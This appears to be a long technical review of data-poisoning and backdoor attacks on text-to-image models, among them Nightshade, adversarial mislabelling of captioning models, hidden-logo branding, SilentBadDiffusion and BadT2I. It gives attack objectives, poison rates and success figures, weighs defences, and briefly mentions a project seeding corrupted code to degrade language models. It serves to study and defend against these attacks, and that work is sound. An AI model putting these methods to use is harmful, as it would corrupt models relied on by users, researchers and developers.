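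The collapse required 25,000 poisoned images, which is 20% of the training data if the clean set had 100,000 pairs and a third if it had 50,000. Both shares are much closer to the roughly 20% needed for indiscriminate damage in older research on classifiers than to the tiny share needed to corrupt a single word.

Ding and colleagues tried to explain why so many small attacks ruin subjects that none of them touched. They picture training as an attempt to line up two maps, one of captions and one of images, using the training pairs as fixed points. Their measure of how hard this is, alignment difficulty (AD), adds two averages:

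AD = (α/N) × Σᵢ d(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) × Σᵢ Σₖ | d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yᵢ, yₖ) |

In this formula, xᵢ is the image in pair i, yᵢ is its caption, and N is the number of pairs. The distance d is between 0 and 1 and is calculated with CLIP. The first average is high when images do not match their own captions. The second is high when similar images have dissimilar captions or dissimilar images have similar captions. The weight α, which the researchers set to 0.8, determines how much each average contributes.

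Poisoning one concept barely changes AD because it affects so few pairs. The model can learn the wrong picture for "bird" as easily as the right one, and its other associations stay the same. But if the training data also ties "chandelier" to hats, "hat" to bicycles, and so on for hundreds of words, each word is paired with its genuine pictures, its false ones, and the false pictures of neighbouring words. Ding and colleagues think the model then learns a weighted average of the conflicting features. An average of a bird and a chandelier may not look like either one, or like any recognizable object.

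The images fit this account. As the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500, the cross-attention maps for the unpoisoned words "seashell" and "balloon" turned into scattered noise, and the images became incoherent. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute collapse to conflicting training signals. They try to avoid collapse because a collapsed model is useless for a backdoor.

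The mathematical support is weaker than the visual evidence. Ding and colleagues prove that AD can increase with the number of poisoned concepts, assuming the concepts start out well separated. They only conjecture that a high AD causes collapse, and they cannot say at what value it should happen. They tested the conjecture by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs for each poisoned concept. The table gives accuracy on unpoisoned concepts. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a cut-off that 90% of the clean model's images passed.

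| Poisoned concepts | Poison rate | AD, dirty-label | Accuracy, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 63% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

Accuracy falls as AD rises within each kind of attack, but this relationship doesn't hold between the two kinds. Clean-label poisoning of 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poisoning of 100, yet its accuracy is 55%, compared with 66% for the dirty-label attack. A likely reason is that AD uses distances computed by CLIP. CLIP still encodes a Nightshade picture of a dog mostly as a dog, while the generator's own extractor encodes it as something closer to a cat. AD would then underestimate the conflict in the data as the generator encodes it, so it explains the trend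 better than it predicts damage.

A further difficulty is that the number of poisoned concepts and the poison rate rise together in this experiment, so either might be responsible. Ding and colleagues also trained models on CIFAR-10, a dataset with only ten classes of object, and those results help to separate the two. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of all the training pairs were false, but accuracy on the two remaining classes was still 87%. A high poison rate was not enough to bring down a model with so few concepts to confuse. (The CIFAR-10 results are erratic, though. With only two classes poisoned, accuracy on the other eight was 62%.)

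Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, also suggest that general collapse takes a lot of poison. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 pairs from 100 of the classes. When they poisoned half of those classes, accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 57%. It fell to 19% only when they poisoned all 100, which made every pair in the fine-tuning set false.

Which words are poisoned seems to matter little. Poisoning 500 less common nouns damaged Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost as much as poisoning the 500 most common. The model under attack matters more. With 100 poisoned concepts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had a CLIP accuracy of 85%, but many of its images were just blocks of a single colour, and only 18% both matched the prompt and looked good by an automatic measure. Ding and colleagues suspect that the component that turns features back into a picture handles unfamiliar features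 poorly.

### How many images a real dataset would need

Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed for a successful attack grew in proportion to the number of clean ones, and was typically about 2% of the clean pairs related to the concept. For a concept with 2,260 related pairs, that is about 45 images, which is consistent with the result for 50.

Under the rule, the number of poisoned images an attacker would need in LAION-Aesthetics varies widely by word. "Alien" and its related words account for 0.012% of the 600 million pairs, or 72,000, so an attacker would need about 1,440 poisoned images. "Night" and its related words account for 1.69%, or about 10.1 million pairs, so the attacker would need about 203,000. One determined person could make and post 1,440 images, but 203,000 would take an organised or automated campaign.

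Both figures are extrapolations. No experiment placed poisoned images in a training set of 600 million pairs, and the calculation assumes that a straight line fitted to far smaller numbers continues to hold. For "alien", the calculation extends the line to about 32 times the average of 2,260 related pairs in the data for the model trained from scratch, and for "night", to almost 4,500 times that average. The estimate for "alien" is therefore more believable.

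The size of the dataset is uncertain too. Ding and colleagues put LAION-Aesthetics at 120 million pairs, a fifth of the figure in the Nightshade paper, probably because the two studies used different versions. If the word frequencies were the same in the smaller version, the estimate for "alien" would fall to about 290 images. An attacker would also have to make more images than the rule requires, since the scraper would miss some and the developer's filters would reject others.

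### Further training on clean data

The poison can persist when developers update a generator with new data, as they often do. Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept with 500 images and then trained the model on clean pairs only. After 200,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

This result shows that the poison persists strongly through a routine update, but it is weaker evidence that the poison would survive a deliberate repair. If the clean pairs were a random sample, a word with a frequency of 0.04% would appear in only about 80 of the 200,000 captions, so the further training would have given the model few chances to relearn it. A developer who knew which concept had been poisoned could instead train the model on thousands of clean pictures of it, and this experiment does not show how well that would work.

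Recovery from general collapse is also incomplete. Ding and colleagues took the model with 500 clean-label poisoned concepts, whose accuracy over all concepts had fallen to 57%, and fine-tuned it on clean pairs. Accuracy rose to 66% after 5,000 pairs and 70% after 10,000, but only to 73% after 30,000. By then the model had been trained on more clean pairs in the repair than poisoned pairs in the attack, and it had regained half of its lost accuracy. The researchers advise going back to a copy saved before the poisoning, which is sensible for a developer who knows when the poisoning began and has a copy from before then.

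### Poisoning as protection for artists

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a last resort against companies that use people's work without permission. Website owners can ask scrapers to stay away, and some developers offer opt-out lists, but compliance is largely voluntary and artists have little way of checking it. Nightshade gives developers a financial reason to comply. If scraping without permission brings in images that damage the model, a developer must pay for filtering or retraining, which makes licensed pictures comparatively cheaper. On this view, Nightshade works if it makes unlicensed data less attractive, even if it doesn't destroy a model.

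Shan and colleagues report more than 250,000 downloads in the five days after they released Nightshade. Download counts do not measure how many altered pictures are online or how many have ended up in a training set. The 2% rule suggests that individual artists could protect unusual subjects or their own styles more easily than common ones. To affect "night", almost all of those early users would have to contribute a picture of night altered towards the same second concept.

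The main objection to Nightshade is that much of the harm falls on people who have done nothing to the artist. Users of the model, including students and small businesses that rely on free generators, get wrong pictures even though they had no say in how the developer collected the data. Researchers who download a public dataset for non-commercial work receive the same altered images as a company that ignored an opt-out request. Because the effect spreads to related words, poisoning one style can also affect requests for the style of another artist, who may have been happy to be included. Someone who wants to misrepresent a competitor's product or a group of people can also use the published method.

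A defender of Nightshade can reply that the developer chose to train on pictures without asking, and could have prevented the harm by asking. That reply is quite convincing when a company scrapes pages whose owners have told it not to, but less so when a university group uses somebody else's dataset and cannot tell which artists objected. The experiments suggest that the side effects are likely to be limited. Poisoning one concept mainly damages that concept and closely related ones, and general collapse took a poison rate of several per cent or more. Scattered uploads by artists would be unlikely to reach that rate in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs. A small fine-tuning set made mostly of altered art would be more exposed.

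Poison Fountain, a protest project that began in 2026, encourages website owners to add links that lead AI companies' scrapers to corrupted material. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, this material includes code with subtle logical errors, intended to make language models worse. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, citing a source who spoke to The Register. The project points to research showing that small amounts of poison can be effective, but that research mostly concerns attacks on a particular word or behaviour. Making a model worse at programming in general is closer to the collapse experiments, which used much higher poison rates. Unlike Nightshade, whose users alter only their own pictures, Poison Fountain does not protect any particular work, so the only argument for it is that slowing AI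 development is worth the harm to people who use the models.

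## Images altered to make captioning models mislabel them

Many developers of image generators now replace most of the web captions in their training data with captions generated by a model. This defeats the simplest kind of poisoning, because a true caption replaces the attacker's false one, but attackers can target the captioning model instead. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) altered images so that captioning models described them wrongly, then showed that the wrong captions could poison a generator (*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*).

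### Why developers rewrite captions

Web captions often have little to do with the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's paper on the image generator DALL-E 3, shows a photograph of a quilt with the web caption "is he finished...just about!" OpenAI's captioning model wrote "a quilt with an iron on it". OpenAI found that generators trained mostly on captions generated by this model followed prompts better. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), Segalis, Valevski and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion on rewritten captions, and the share of images that people judged successful rose from 29% to 48%.

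Wu and colleagues checked the documentation of 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2024. They found nothing about the training data or captions of SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. The documentation for nine of the other ten explicitly mentions images from the internet. The two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, relied on web captions, while all eight from DALL-E 3 onwards used a captioning model. OpenAI and Google built their own, but the developers of the other six used models that anyone can download.

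Newer projects do the same. *GPIC* (2026) describes a collection of 100 million images captioned by a small public model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. *InternVL-U* (2026) names another public model, Qwen2.5-VL.

Some developers still use web captions. Betker and colleagues trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones because they worried that the generator would otherwise learn patterns peculiar to the captioning model. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Qwen-Image's developers combined web text, new captions and a fusion of the two. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a system that keeps web captions if they match their images well.

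### What recaptioning does to poisoned pairs

Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw statues when people ask for cats. The table shows three ways to attempt this and what happens to each when the developer rewrites the captions.

| Attack | Picture posted online | Web caption | New caption | What the generator trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | An ordinary statue | "cat" | "statue" | A correct pair |
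| Clean-label image, as in Nightshade | A cat, altered to resemble a statue to the generator | "cat" | "cat" | Statue features with the word "cat" |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A statue, altered to resemble a cat to the captioning model | Anything | "cat" | A statue with the word "cat" |

In adversarial mislabelling, the developer's own captioning model, rather than the attacker, generates the false caption. This creates the dirty-label pair after any checks the developer ran on the original web text.

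Mismatched pairs can still have some effect if the developer keeps a few web captions. With DALL-E 3's mixture of web and generated captions, a mismatched picture would appear with its false caption about 5% of the time. Applied to the Nightshade paper's baseline test, that rate would cut the attacker's share from 18% to about 1%. A captioning model that receives the web text along with the picture, as Nucleus-Image's sometimes does, might also copy a false caption into the one it writes.

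Recaptioning could make expired domains more useful to an attacker. If a developer replaces the dataset's original captions with generated ones, the attacker would no longer need a domain whose images had suitable captions. An altered image on any expired domain could get the caption the attacker wants.

### From a statue to a "cat"

Like Stable Diffusion, a captioning model has a feature extractor, which the attack targets. A language model then writes a description from the extracted features.

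The attacker collects clear pictures of statues and cats and matches each statue with a cat. For each match, the attacker's software solves a problem much like Nightshade's, but with the captioning model's feature extractor, φ, in place of the generator's:

minimise over δ: D( φ(xᵣ + δ), φ(xₜ) ), subject to |δ| < ε

Here xᵣ is the picture of the statue, xₜ is the picture of the cat, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. As before, δ is the change to the pixels and D is the distance between the two sets of features.

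When D is small, the language model receives nearly the same numbers as it would for the cat, so it writes a detailed caption about a cat. A person still sees a statue. The generator uses a different feature extractor, which the attack did not target, so it probably still encodes the picture mostly as a statue. After training on enough statues captioned as cats, the generator draws a statue when a user types "cat".

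Wu and colleagues tried to make three public captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, mislabel altered images, using 25 pairs of concepts from each of two image collections. They counted a caption as a success only if it named the attacker's concept, omitted the real one, and, according to CLIP, was closer to the attacker's chosen picture than to the real picture. The success rate was 71–73% on images from LAION-Aesthetics and 89–93% on Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has more detailed photographs. The researchers suggest that a detailed picture leaves more room to hide the changes than a single object on a blank background.

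The false captions were about as long as normal ones, so a developer could not find them by looking for short or vague descriptions. Rewording the captioning instruction did not help either. CogVLM gave similarly wrong captions with all five wordings the researchers tried, probably because its feature extractor produced much the same numbers each time.

### Effects on image generators

The researchers tested the second half of the attack by fine-tuning existing generators on 12,500 pairs, including 125 poisoned images for each of 25 concepts. They measured failure with CLIP, as in the Nightshade study. With CogVLM's captions, the failure rate was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX.

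Smaller numbers of poisoned images also had a large effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisoned images per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

Each attack used 125 poisoned images, so the 25 attacks together made up 3,125 of the 12,500 pairs, a poison rate of 25%. The researchers chose their targets from the 100 most common concepts. Even if every one of the 9,375 clean pairs showed one of those concepts, each concept would have had only about 94 clean pairs on average, fewer than the 125 poisoned ones in each attack. Like Nightshade's fine-tuning tests, this is weak evidence of how the attacks would work on a dataset with thousands of clean pictures of cats.

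The training tests also included only images that had already fooled the captioning model. At the success rates above, an attacker would have to alter roughly 135 to 175 images to get 125 mislabelled ones.

Wu and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 500 poisoned images for each of the 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the data in total, the failure rate was 97%. Training from scratch is closer to how a developer would train a new model, but this was a single run on a fairly small dataset. The 9% baseline comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a clean model trained on only 500,000 pairs might fail more often.

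The paper describes its altered images as more potent than ordinary mismatched pairs. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they did better in all six comparisons, by 1 to 10 percentage points. The researchers think this is because the altered images produce a higher loss and therefore larger changes to the model's weights. But the advantage almost disappeared on SDXL (94% against 93%), and the ordinary pairs did slightly better on FLUX (100% against 99%). It is safer to conclude that a caption from a fooled captioning model does about as much damage as one an attacker wrote by hand.

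### Cleaning the pictures first

A developer can try to disrupt the attacker's pixel changes by altering a copy of each picture before captioning it. The generator still trains on the original, so the alteration affects only the caption.

JPEG compression reduced the mislabelling rate to zero and the generator's failure rate to 4%. Blurring reduced them to 11% and 9%. Adding random noise worked less well, leaving 26% of images mislabelled and a failure rate of 58%. All three methods need little computation, although the paper does not measure how much they harm the captions of normal pictures. The tests covered only the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to attack, so the rates are rough.

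The researchers also tried filters, each set to reject 5% of clean pairs. A filter for image quality removed 6% of the poison, and one for caption quality removed 1%. A filter that rejected pairs with an unusually high training loss removed 45%. That would still leave about 69 of 125 poisoned images, enough for a failure rate of over 80%, as the table above suggests. Comparing each picture with its new caption using CLIP caught all the poison.

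An attacker who allowed for the defences when altering the pictures could still get past both the image transformations and the CLIP check. Wu and colleagues expect a "cat-and-mouse game" that makes training on scraped images more expensive. Their test favoured the attacker by assuming that the attacker knew the developer's methods and settings. The attacker has to post the pictures before the developer captions them, so the developer can change the defences in the meantime.

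The most effective defence was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. Even against the better-prepared attacker, it reduced mislabelling to 1.7%. But it also removed detail from clean pictures, and the average CLIP score between pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the pairs then scored below 0.2, a cutoff developers commonly use to discard pairs. A generator trained on the captions of purified clean images produced visibly worse pictures, including one with no birds for a prompt that asked for two small birds on rocks.

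DiffPure is also slow, taking over 26 days to purify 50,000 images on one graphics processor. At that speed, a collection the size of GPIC would need about 140 years of processor time, though newer processors would reduce this. The researchers used an existing purification model trained on ImageNet, with its standard settings. A model designed for the developer's own images might do less harm to the captions.

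### Using several captioning models

Some developers caption each picture with more than one model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA*, describe an image generator from Nvidia whose developers used four, to make the captions more accurate and varied. During training, their software chooses caption i with this probability:

P(i) = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Here cᵢ is the caption's CLIP score. If the temperature, τ, is close to zero, the software almost always chooses the caption with the highest score. A higher temperature makes the captions' probabilities of being chosen more even.

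Wu and colleagues imitated this system with three captioning models and tested it against the better-prepared attacker. With the most random setting, 38% of the altered pictures got the attacker's caption, and the generator's failure rate was 60%. If only one of the three models were fooled, it would supply about a third of the captions, so the other two probably described most of the pictures correctly. When the software always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% of the altered pictures got the attacker's caption, and the failure rate was 84%.

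Random choice is therefore safer, and it seems to reduce quality very little. In a test by Xie and colleagues, random choice and choice by CLIP score led to almost identical image quality (FID of 6.15 and 6.12) and similar agreement between images and prompts (27.13 and 27.26). Random choice is still a weak defence, since most of the generated images were wrong.

A stricter approach would be to discard any picture whose captions disagree about its main subject. This would be possible with the dataset in *MONET* (2026), which includes captions from four models. Other projects already use a second model to check the first one's captions, as Oh and colleagues did. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), which concerns image search, the second model scores each description from 0 to 10, and the captioning model tries again if the score is below 5. If only the captioning model misidentified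 an altered statue, the second model would probably give the caption a low score. But the captioning model might repeat the mistake, so rejecting the picture would be safer than retrying. These checks are meant for ordinary errors, and nobody appears to have tested them against deliberately altered pictures.

### Conditions for a real attack

The main attack requires a copy of the captioning model. Attackers can plausibly get one in many cases, because many developers use public models and often name them. Without the right model, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. A version designed to work on unfamiliar models succeeded 58% of the time on average across the three public models. It also made commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google mislabel images often enough to poison a generator, although Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

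An attacker also has to predict which captioning model a developer will use. A developer may name the model only after captioning the dataset, and pictures already online keep the alterations made for older models. This is a problem for Hemlock, a tool for artists that Wu and colleagues plan to release as another deterrent to unauthorised training, because pictures altered to fool today's captioning models might have little effect on later ones.

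The changes to the pixels must also survive until captioning. Wu and colleagues used images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and did not report what happens if a website or scraper later resizes or crops them. Compression completely stopped the basic attack, and many websites compress uploaded pictures as JPEGs, so some sites would probably disable it by accident. Filtering by image quality seems to be a smaller obstacle, since the quality filter removed only 6% of the poisoned images.

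No independent group appears to have repeated the whole attack. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, provides newer evidence for the first half, making captioning models mislabel images. By changing about 1.2% of an image, Parekh made the models produce a chosen caption 94–96% of the time, and the same change worked on different images. The study did not train an image generator on these captions.

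## Hidden logos, copied pictures and triggers in shared image sets

People often fine-tune an existing image generator on a small set of pictures, either to get a particular style or to improve its images in general. Many download the set ready-made from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Small sets suit an attacker because 500 poisoned pairs would be a tiny fraction of LAION-400M but a sixth of a set of 3,000. An attacker can also upload a new set and control every pair in it.

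*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a poisoned image set can make generators advertise. In its scenario, a company owner hides the company's logo in a set of attractive pictures and uploads the set. A user who fine-tunes a generator on it and asks for a backpack on a sunny hill gets a backpack with the logo on it. The attack needs no trigger, and the poison is clean-label because the captions still describe the pictures correctly.

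### Blending a logo into a picture

If an attacker pastes the logo onto each picture at random, people spot it easily, and a generator trained on the pictures draws it prominently, like a watermark. Jang and colleagues therefore automated a more careful method.

The researchers first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of the logo until it could draw it. Their software then slightly edited each picture in the dataset several times, using a prompt that asked for the logo. The logo tended to appear where a logo could plausibly be, such as on the chair in a tarot card. A detection program marked that region, and the software redrew only that region of the original picture, in the picture's own style, and sharpened the details. The software skipped pictures in which the logo repeatedly failed to blend, such as smooth snowfields, and the researchers gave priority to busy pictures.

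Nightshade and the attack on captioning models rely on pixel changes tuned to a particular feature extractor. A hidden logo is an ordinary visible object, so the attacker does not need to know which generator the victim will use. JPEG compression, which stopped the basic captioning attack, would probably leave the logo intact.

### Why repetition is enough

Jang and colleagues first tested the idea by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never described the toy. When they asked the model for scenes such as a campfire, the toy appeared in all the images.

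This happens because no word in the captions indicates when to draw the toy, so the model learns it as a general feature of the pictures, as it does their lighting or colours. Fine-tuning for style depends on the same effect. Someone who trains a model on tarot cards wants it to pick up the line work and borders even though the captions do not describe them.

Rewriting the captions might weaken the attack, because the generative model could link the logo to a word in any caption that mentioned it. But a captioning model could easily overlook a small logo in a busy picture.

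### How often the logo appeared

The researchers tested two datasets, one of 3,000 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney and one of 78 tarot cards. They used eight invented logos so that no model or rater would already know them. After fine-tuning, they generated 100 images from new prompts that did not mention a logo and used a detection program to count the images in which the logo appeared.

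| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated images with the logo, Midjourney set | Generated images with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

In every case, the logo was only about half as common in the generated images as in the training pictures. Shan and colleagues found the opposite with mismatched pairs, which had far more effect than their share of the data would suggest. The model may learn a small logo less reliably than a whole subject because the logo is only one detail among many and varies in size, position and style from picture to picture.

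People and OpenAI's GPT-4o confirmed the logo in 85% of the images that the detector had counted as successes. Nobody checked the images it had rejected, so the detector may also have missed some logos, and the measured success rate could be too high or too low.

The length of training also affects whether the logo appears. It first appeared in a test image after about 10 passes through the data, on average, when every Midjourney picture contained it, and after 28 when a quarter of them did. A user who stopped training early might see few logos or none.

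The attack needs far fewer poisoned pictures when the logo is tied to a text cue. In one variant, the researchers took a phrase that people often use in prompts and added it only to the captions of the poisoned pictures. In another, they put the logo only on pictures of one everyday object. When 5% of the Midjourney set carried the logo, it appeared in 46% of images generated with the phrase and 49% of images of the object. At 1%, the figures were 6.5% and 8.5%. Without a cue, the logo appeared in only 26% of generated images even when half of the set was altered. The cue helps because few clean pictures share it.

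### Whether anyone would notice

To test whether people could spot the altered training pictures, Jang and colleagues showed each rater 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time in mixed order. They told the raters that some might have been manipulated and asked which were suitable for training. The raters flagged at most 1.5% of either kind as manipulated, but they easily caught pasted logos. GPT-4o flagged about 6% of the altered pictures and a similar share of the originals.

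These results apply to pictures judged one at a time, after the researchers had removed failed attempts. Someone scrolling through a page of thumbnails might do better, because the same symbol would keep appearing. GPT-4o found more of the logos when it was shown several pictures at once, but still missed some.

The fine-tuned model also passed ordinary quality tests, so a user who checked only those would have no reason to suspect the data. Its images matched their prompts almost as well as those of a model trained on the original Midjourney pictures, with CLIP scores of 0.313 and 0.314 respectively. On the tarot set, similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

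### A protected picture in pieces

A different attack makes a generator reproduce one particular picture that was never in its training data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this method SilentBadDiffusion in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. Their hypothetical attacker owns the copyright in the picture and wants a developer's model to copy it in order to sue the developer.

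If the picture shows a blue bird in a red hat under a striped umbrella, a vision-language model lists the main parts and describes each in a phrase, and a second program cuts the parts out. A language model then writes new captions that each contain one of the phrases, and an image generator paints a new scene around the matching part. One poisoned pair might show the hat on a shop shelf, and another the umbrella on a beach. The researchers split each picture into about five parts on average.

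Every caption is true, so these pairs are clean-label too. A copy-detection program, SSCD, compares each new picture with the protected one, and the attacker's software remakes any that are too similar. The poisoned set has to satisfy two conditions:

S( G(t), x* ) > 0.5 and S( x, x* ) < τ for every poisoned picture x

Here x* is the protected picture, t is the trigger prompt, G(t) is the picture the trained model draws for that prompt, and S is the SSCD similarity. The limit τ is no higher than the similarity between x* and the closest clean picture in the dataset. In the experiments, the similarity between x* and the closest poisoned picture averaged about 0.44, so a search of the dataset for copies of x* would probably have found none.

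The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases. During fine-tuning, the model learns the detailed appearance of the part each phrase describes, and the trigger makes it draw all the parts in one image. Ordinary prompts contain at most a few of the phrases and give normal results.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 different target pictures for each of two datasets. At a 10% poison rate, 33% of the images generated from the trigger copied a protected picture in the Pokémon dataset, and 48% did in the Midjourney dataset. An image counted as a copy if its SSCD score was above 0.5, a threshold from earlier research on copying, not the test a court would apply.

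The paper's abstract says that a poison rate of 0.20% is enough to produce copyrighted images, which is true but incomplete without the success rate. The table combines results from two of the paper's experiments on Midjourney pictures, ordered by poison rate.

| Poisoned pictures (average) | Clean pictures | Poison rate | Generated images that copied the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
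| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

At 0.20%, about one image in 88 was a copy. For most attacks this would be a failure, but a person looking for evidence needs only one copy and can try the prompt hundreds of times. (The 1.1% is an average over 20 targets, so some may have been much harder to copy than others.)

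Success in this table follows the poison rate more closely than the number of poisoned pictures. All 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 clean ones did little better than 36 among 10,000. An attacker would therefore need more poisoned pictures for a larger set, at least within this range.

### Why stronger models copy more readily

The attack requires the model to remember the details of each part and draw five parts together from one prompt. Early generators often left out or merged some of the things described in a prompt. Following long prompts more accurately makes a model more useful, but it also makes the model better at reassembling the protected picture.

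To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked five versions of Stable Diffusion at a 10% poison rate. The share of copies on the Midjourney targets rose from 18% for version 1.1 to 33%, 45% and 48% for versions 1.2 to 1.4, but fell slightly to 45% for version 1.5. The researchers cite other work that found version 1.5 a little worse than 1.4 at combining elements, which is consistent with their explanation.

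The trend is convincing for these five models, but they share a design and differ mainly in how long they trained, so they are weak evidence for a title about diffusion models in general. Jang and colleagues did not find a similar rise with hidden logos. FLUX, the newest of their three generators, included the logo in 24% of images, compared with 45% for Stable Diffusion XL, though Jang and colleagues warn against direct comparisons because the models differ in design and resolution. Drawing one logo does not require a model to combine parts, so there is less reason to expect a stronger model to be more vulnerable.

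### Backdoors that need control of training

In Silent Branding and SilentBadDiffusion, the attacker changes only the data. Many backdoor attacks on image generators also require control of the training process, even when the paper's title mentions data poisoning.

One example is BadT2I, from Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. They assume that the victim has either paid an untrustworthy company to train the model or downloaded a model that the attacker had already trained. The attacker chooses the loss function, which has two terms:

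L = λ × L(backdoor) + (1 − λ) × L(normal)

The first loss term trains the model to produce the attacker's response to the trigger. The second penalises it for differing from a frozen clean copy when the trigger is absent, and λ balances the two terms. For an object backdoor, the model learns to respond to a prompt containing the trigger and the word "dog" as the clean copy responds to "cat". Someone who could only upload pictures could not add the second term.

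Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three kinds of backdoor. Placing a fixed image in the corner of the picture succeeded 89–99% of the time, replacing one object with another 66–73%, and imposing a style 60–76%. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed, with FID between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model.

They also planted the corner image using poisoned pairs and the ordinary loss, which is closer to what a dataset attacker could do. The backdoor still worked, but the model reproduced the corner image less accurately and produced worse ordinary images than with the two-term loss. When the trigger was a phrase of common words, prompts containing only some of those words could also activate the backdoor, and the researchers had to alter the training again to prevent this. So poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor, but an attacker who also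 controls training can make it more precise and harder to discover by accident.

### What poisoned data does by itself

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), Pan, Yao and colleagues examined five earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models, including BadT2I. All five changed the training objective as well as the data, and three also changed how the finished model generates images. Pan and colleagues therefore kept the standard training procedure and contaminated only the dataset, as Gu and colleagues had done with classifiers in 2017.

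They put a small visual mark on pictures of other things and captioned them all as one target, such as a garbage truck. They left the real pictures of garbage trucks unmarked. At a 10% poison rate, they asked the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 1,000 photos of a garbage truck:

| Result | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the mark | 54% |
| Garbage truck, with the mark | 19.4% |
| Garbage truck, no mark | 26.1% |
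| Wrong object, no mark | 0.5% |

The second row is the most surprising, because no real picture of a garbage truck in the training set carried the mark. The model had learned to associate the mark with the caption's words as well as the wrong objects.

The mark appeared in 73.4% of the generated images, compared with a poison rate of 10%. As in the earlier example of dogs and cats, a fairer comparison is with the share of poison among captions that mention the target. If the dataset's ten classes were equal in size, about half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks were poisoned. The mark was still more common in the output than among those training pictures, an effect that Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification.

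Most of the marked images showed the right object at poison rates below about 5%, so the main damage was an unwanted mark, but most showed the wrong object at higher rates. The model also copied training pictures more closely when the researchers put the mark on pictures that appeared more than once in the dataset.

Pan and colleagues call the mark a trigger, following research on classifiers, but users give a text-to-image model only text, so the mark can't appear in their input. Anyone who asks for a garbage truck gets the effect. This makes the attack more like the one that swaps dogs for cats than a backdoor that only the attacker can activate. The attack is good evidence that contaminated data alone can alter a diffusion model, but weaker evidence that it can plant a secret trigger.

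### Backdoors with matching captions

BadT2I's object backdoor and Pan and colleagues' main attack use mismatched pairs. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) describes a backdoor whose captions still match their pictures. It combines faint noise in the picture with a trigger spread over the caption's wording and sentence structure, so a defender cannot find it by looking for an odd word. Both changes are to the data, so the method counts as dataset poisoning if the victim's ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor.

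The paper presents this as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. Whether it is the first depends on the definition, since SilentBadDiffusion also used matching pairs and a trigger prompt two years earlier. Pan and colleagues also tested a clean-label version of their attack in 2023 and found that the mark still spread into generated images.

Results with very few poisoned samples need careful interpretation. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate above 90% with only ten poisoned samples and ordinary words as triggers. The method's final step is to train the backdoored model on those samples, which is much easier than getting ten pictures to have the same effect among thousands of clean ones in somebody else's training run.

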